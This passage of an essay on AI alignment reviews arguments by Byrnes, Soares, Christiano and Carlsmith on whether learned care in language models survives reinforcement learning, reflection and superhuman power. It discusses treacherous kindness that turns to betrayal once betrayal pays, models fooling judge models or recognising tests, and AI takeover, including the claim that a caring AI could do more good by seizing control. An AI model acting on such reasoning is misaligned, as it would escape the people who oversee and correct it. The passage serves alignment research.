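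The predictions are rough because several explanations could be true of one model. The question about harm would also have to avoid sounding like an order, since Mythos 5 usually obeyed orders. If a neutral question stopped the attack, developers could train the model further, then repeat the exercise without the question to see whether the model now considered the person unprompted.

These tests don't work if the model recognises them as tests. Researchers can make this less likely by altering the model's internal activity, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5 to help with an audit before its release, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a transcript that never mentions the stranger will be weaker evidence that the model never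 considered the stranger. Researchers will probably need to look inside the models for this reason too.

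## Whether learned care would last in more capable AI

If developers widened the narrow habits of language models like Mythos 5 so that the models cared about people even during long technical tasks, more capable systems might still lack that care. Developers may train them differently, the systems may revise their own motives, and they may become so powerful that nobody can hold them to account.

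### When reward replaces imitation

Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly decent because they learned by imitating people, who are mostly decent. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that a skilful step in a long plan can't be luck, since random steps almost never add up to a plan. In practice, he thinks, an AI can be competent either because it does what a skilled person would do in the same situation or because it searches for actions that achieve its goal. He attributes 99% of current language models' competence to imitation.

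He illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to prove a difficult theorem at each stage of training. The last column gives each improvement in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success.

| After this stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
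| Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

On these guesses, pretraining supplies about 95% of an AI's competence, but not necessarily 95% of its motives. Suppose half of the ways a pretrained network might finish a task treat people well and half treat them badly. Choosing between the two halves takes one bit of information, so eight bits of reinforcement learning could reverse an AI's motives while adding little to its competence.

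Byrnes fears a change of this kind. Some kind behaviour stays kind, and some turns into betrayal once betrayal pays. He thinks the first is much more common in human text. Human raters can't tell them apart, so rewarding kind answers leaves their proportions unchanged. A reward for finishing tasks by any means could favour the second. In a simple model, the odds of treacherous to sincere kindness after n rounds of training are

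o · gⁿ

where o is the odds at the start and g is how much more reward treachery earns in each round. If o is 1 to 99 and g is 1.05, then after 100 rounds the odds are about 1.3 to 1, and treachery is the more common kind. If g is exactly 1, nothing changes. If overseers catch cheating often enough to push g below 1, training makes the system more sincere. Byrnes describes an "exchange rate" at which developers buy competence with kindness, and he doesn't know whether they can get the price down to zero.

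He expects a system that learned only from reward to have no kindness to lose. If it watches a man queue for an ice cream and get one, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and perhaps that the man likes ice cream, but nothing in this makes it want him to have one. Pretraining, by contrast, turns observation directly into behaviour. A network trained on kind replies becomes more likely to write them, even if it has no wish to imitate them.

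*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) applies this to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Byrnes argues that language models may keep relying on imitation, in which case he thinks they will never get far beyond human knowledge and another kind of AI will overtake them. Alternatively, someone may find a way for them to learn mainly from results. His forecast about the limits of language models may well be wrong, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because in both cases the strongest systems would no longer get their abilities from imitating people. He expects such systems to be ruthless unless someone invents a reward function that prevents it.

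One reader replied that reinforcement learning on top of human imitation might produce a system that pursues results but has human-like goals. People often learn from results without changing what they ultimately want. A medical student who wants to cure people aims to pass an exam along the way, and she learns how to study from her marks. If she noticed that cramming for marks was making her a worse doctor, she would probably study differently. Another commenter made a similar point and thought an AI would more likely than not stay kind if developers kept training its character as it learned. Marks and colleagues' view that post-training mostly refines a character the network already has also supports this reply.

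Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years and asked to invent whole new sciences, as humanity did. Something would have to decide which new ideas to keep and train into the network. As those ideas piled up, the influence of the original human text would shrink towards nothing. He doubts that regular character training would help, because it also relies on that text. A model that describes itself as honest tends to continue honestly because people who write that usually do. If everyone who wrote "I'll be honest" then told a lie, the same training would produce a model that lies. Developers could keep an early copy of the model as a judge, but he expects a stronger system to learn to fool it.

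This is a serious objection to leaving an AI to teach itself for centuries. It is weaker for the next few generations of language models, which will probably still start from human text and which developers can test along the way. The experiments so far suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards. Rewarding good programming reduced a small model's compassion for animals, but rewarding harmlessness left Claude's better conduct intact. In the formula, g can be above or below 1.

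### Second thoughts about kindness

An AI might also change its motives by thinking about them. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that kindness would probably not survive this. He imagines an AI that is kind when a smiling person stands in front of its camera but unmoved by people it can't see. A person who noticed this inconsistency in herself might decide that distant people matter too, but the AI might instead decide that its reaction to the smile was a quirk and get rid of it.

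In his other example, an AI is kind when it reasons about particular people but recommends harsh strategies when it reasons about game theory, the mathematics of conflict and cooperation. It might conclude that the theory is right, remove its own kindness, and keep its allies by some other means that worked as well. Soares admits that the details of each example are implausible. He uses them to show that a small difference in how a mind settles its conflicts can greatly change what it ends up wanting.

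Reflection can also make people kinder. In an example from Soares, someone loves to sneer at people outside his group but has a slight doubt about it. When he thinks it over, he sides with the doubt and stops, even though the pleasure was much stronger. By the same reasoning, an AI's faint concern for people could grow as it reflected, and a strong concern could disappear, so how kind an AI is today is a poor guide to how kind it would be after reflection.

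The outcome depends on which of its standards the AI uses to judge the others. If it already cares about people, it has a reason to avoid any line of thought that it expects to make it indifferent, much as a mother would refuse a pill that would stop her loving her son. One participant in a later debate with Soares used this reasoning to argue that an AI with anything like kindness would steer its own development towards something it could still recognise as kind. However, the AI would have to foresee the danger. Soares points out that some people commit themselves to nihilism after reading a few philosophy books, usually without having planned to.

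Another participant thought that the idea of caring about existing beings might stop making sense. Someone from an ancient society might be shocked that we do nothing for the gods in the sky, but that is because we don't think they exist, not because we have become callous. A superintelligence might similarly come to regard "person" and "preference" as confused ideas. However, the comparison works much less well for people than for gods. If a better theory described a frightened patient without using the word "fear", the patient would still exist, and whatever the old word referred to would still be happening to her.

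Language models have an advantage over the AI that Soares imagines because their training text contains most of the arguments that have led people to extend their concern to foreigners, slaves and animals. A model that noticed it was kind only to those in the camera's view would probably think of extending that kindness to others. But the text also contains the arguments for selfishness, and Soares's claim is best understood as a warning that nobody can yet predict which arguments would prevail. Developers could begin to study this by having models work through conflicts between these arguments and measuring how their behavior changes.

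### Care for those who cannot hit back

People may treat one another well partly because they live among near-equals who can catch and punish them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates this with himself, as a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist starts from the theory that people act largely to win prestige. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that he pictures this because it could happen, whereas a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so it would never picture getting caught and nothing would hold it back. If so, Approval Reward can make people of similar power cooperate, but it can't make a far more powerful AI kind to them.

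The optimist argues that Byrnes seems to care about being honest, and that his fear of exposure follows from that. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he happily contradicts people in public when he is sure he is right, knowing they will think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would feel the opposite in both cases. The difference is crucial for AI because a ruthless system that was merely afraid of getting caught would wait until it had a better plan.

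The pessimist also argues that even sincere pride won't last without occasional contact with people who can approve or object. People's thinking and behavior do deteriorate in isolation, or when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who had great but not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people need such contact, researchers might find out why and design an AI that doesn't need it. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only when the mind is set up in a particular way.

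One statesman is weak evidence, especially as he did not have absolute power. Parents, pet owners and animal advocates are much more common examples, and they show that care doesn't require the recipient to be an equal. A newborn can't punish her parents, and a hen will never know that somebody campaigned to get her out of a cage.

But all of these carers have equals. Neighbours and courts watch parents, and campaigners have fellow campaigners whose respect they want. A person who secretly gives money to help animals is closer to the position of a powerful AI, since the animals can't object and nobody would notice if she stopped. Her generosity suggests that care can continue without supervision. But she learned to care among people who praised and corrected her, and she still lives among them.

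An AI might go through something similar. During training it is weaker than its developers, who can correct it, and they hope that what it learns then will last once they can't. The human examples show that this is possible for a human mind, but they also suggest that it may not happen often. Most people who are fond of animals also eat them, and an AI that treated people the way people treat farm animals would be a disaster.

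### How little would be enough

People stopped needing horses for most work long ago, but there are still plenty of horses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says this is because some people care about them and enjoy having them. He accepts that people would be safe from an AI that felt the same way about them, provided it preferred having people to having anything it could build from their atoms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued with him online about how strong that feeling would have to be.

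Christiano thought that a tiny amount might do. He had in mind an AI that spends a millionth of its resources, or even a trillionth, on giving weaker beings what they want. Some arithmetic shows what such shares would buy. The fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth is

(R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun. That is about one part in two billion. An AI that wanted to capture all the Sun's light could therefore leave the Earth its share if it was willing to give up a billionth, but not if it would give up only a trillionth. Christiano drew a similar line. At a billionth, he didn't think people would have to die at all. At a trillionth, he took more seriously the possibility that they would survive only as stored copies of their minds.

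He began with the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. He was confident that humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weaker beings. Such a small expense hardly affects survival, so natural selection had little reason to remove it, and the same might be true of training. A mind with a messy collection of preferences also has many chances to include a kind one. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being kind, the chance of at least one would be

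1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Preferences from the same training are not independent, so the real chance could be much lower or higher. Christiano added that AI systems learn to imitate people known to be kind, and that being kind to people helps the systems do well during training.

Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped human motives when our ancestors were not very intelligent, and has had little time to change them since, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often reduced its reward, training would eventually remove even a trace of it. Christiano also estimated around a 50% chance that an AI takeover, if it happened, would kill billions of people.

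Soares conceded that even a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people an enjoyable future if the AI cared about existing people in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would. He guessed that if humanity met a young alien civilisation, people would want to teach the aliens about friendship before granting their wishes. An AI with a slight concern for weaker beings could likewise prefer to spend its trillionth on an improved version of them. It would also have to decide what counts as satisfying a preference, such as whether giving a baby what it wants includes letting it grow up.

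Christiano replied that ordinary kindness deals with most of this. A kind person who tries to help and finds that the others hate it stops and tries something else, and if she is afraid of doing harm, she can leave them alone. Soares answered that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as teenagers might if they had the power to make their current philosophy permanent. By the end of the exchange, he had come to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them.

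Christiano is probably right that an AI needs much less understanding to avoid killing people than to give them the best possible future. Almost no interpretation of what people want includes their own extinction, and a model would learn that from human text. But a weak preference for sparing people must also outweigh any competing preferences. Another reader of the exchange observed that people spend some money on protecting animals but far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Competition between AI systems could weaken protection for people further, since a system that reserved resources for them would be at a disadvantage to one that didn't. A small amount of care would save people only if sparing them took few resources and didn't conflict with the AI's other goals.

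### Values that do not have to be perfect

Much of this debate assumes that an AI will eventually remake the world according to its values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenged that assumption in a 2025 critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that if an AI optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values, people would probably find the result almost worthless. He also thinks it plausible that current methods produce AI systems with strange motives. But he argues that only an AI meant to rule without correction needs exactly the right values, and that developers should instead try to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power.

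Even perfect values or intense care for people would not prevent an AI takeover, because an AI that wanted the best for everyone could do more to bring that about by taking control.

Carlsmith puts more trust in motives that apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest woman refuses to tell a lie today even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. If she were trying to minimise the number of lies, she would tell this one, but her honesty rules it out. He wants an AI to rule out resisting shutdown or seizing power in the same way.

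Carlsmith thinks errors in an AI's concept do less harm when the AI uses the concept to filter options than when it pursues the concept as a goal. Programs that recognise cats in photographs make mistakes that no person would make, especially when someone has altered the picture to fool them, yet they do well on most new photographs. Asking such a program to find the most catlike image possible is riskier, because the search will favour images that the program wrongly rates as catlike. Carlsmith also compares an honest AI with a "schmonest" one, whose concept matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The schmonest AI may still tell the truth whenever the truth matters. People's concepts of honesty also differ slightly, yet they can often trust one another.

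Care could both limit how an AI treats people and give it a goal to pursue. A nurse with a slightly odd idea of comfort will still recognise that a patient is frightened and refuse to drug her against her will. The nurse's idea becomes dangerous if she gets control of the hospital and reorganises it to produce as much of what she considers comfort as possible. An AI's learned care might therefore be good enough to stop it from hurting people long before it was good enough to direct the future.

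The filter has weaknesses of its own. An AI that is also pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful plan that none of its prohibitions covers. If a prohibition has too little weight, a large enough expected gain will override it, and if it has too much, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith thinks these problems are more manageable while AI systems can't easily take over, because the AI has to consider that a plan to seize power might fail. His argument gives little reassurance about a system that behaves well in training only to hide what it wants.

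Carlsmith considers the existing arguments that values are fragile fairly underdeveloped, and he has seen no comparable argument that a refusal to seize power is fragile. But he doesn't treat the matter as settled in his favour. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien, poorly understood motives. If developers have to rely on such systems for a while, he wants them to use the early ones to find a safer way of building the next.
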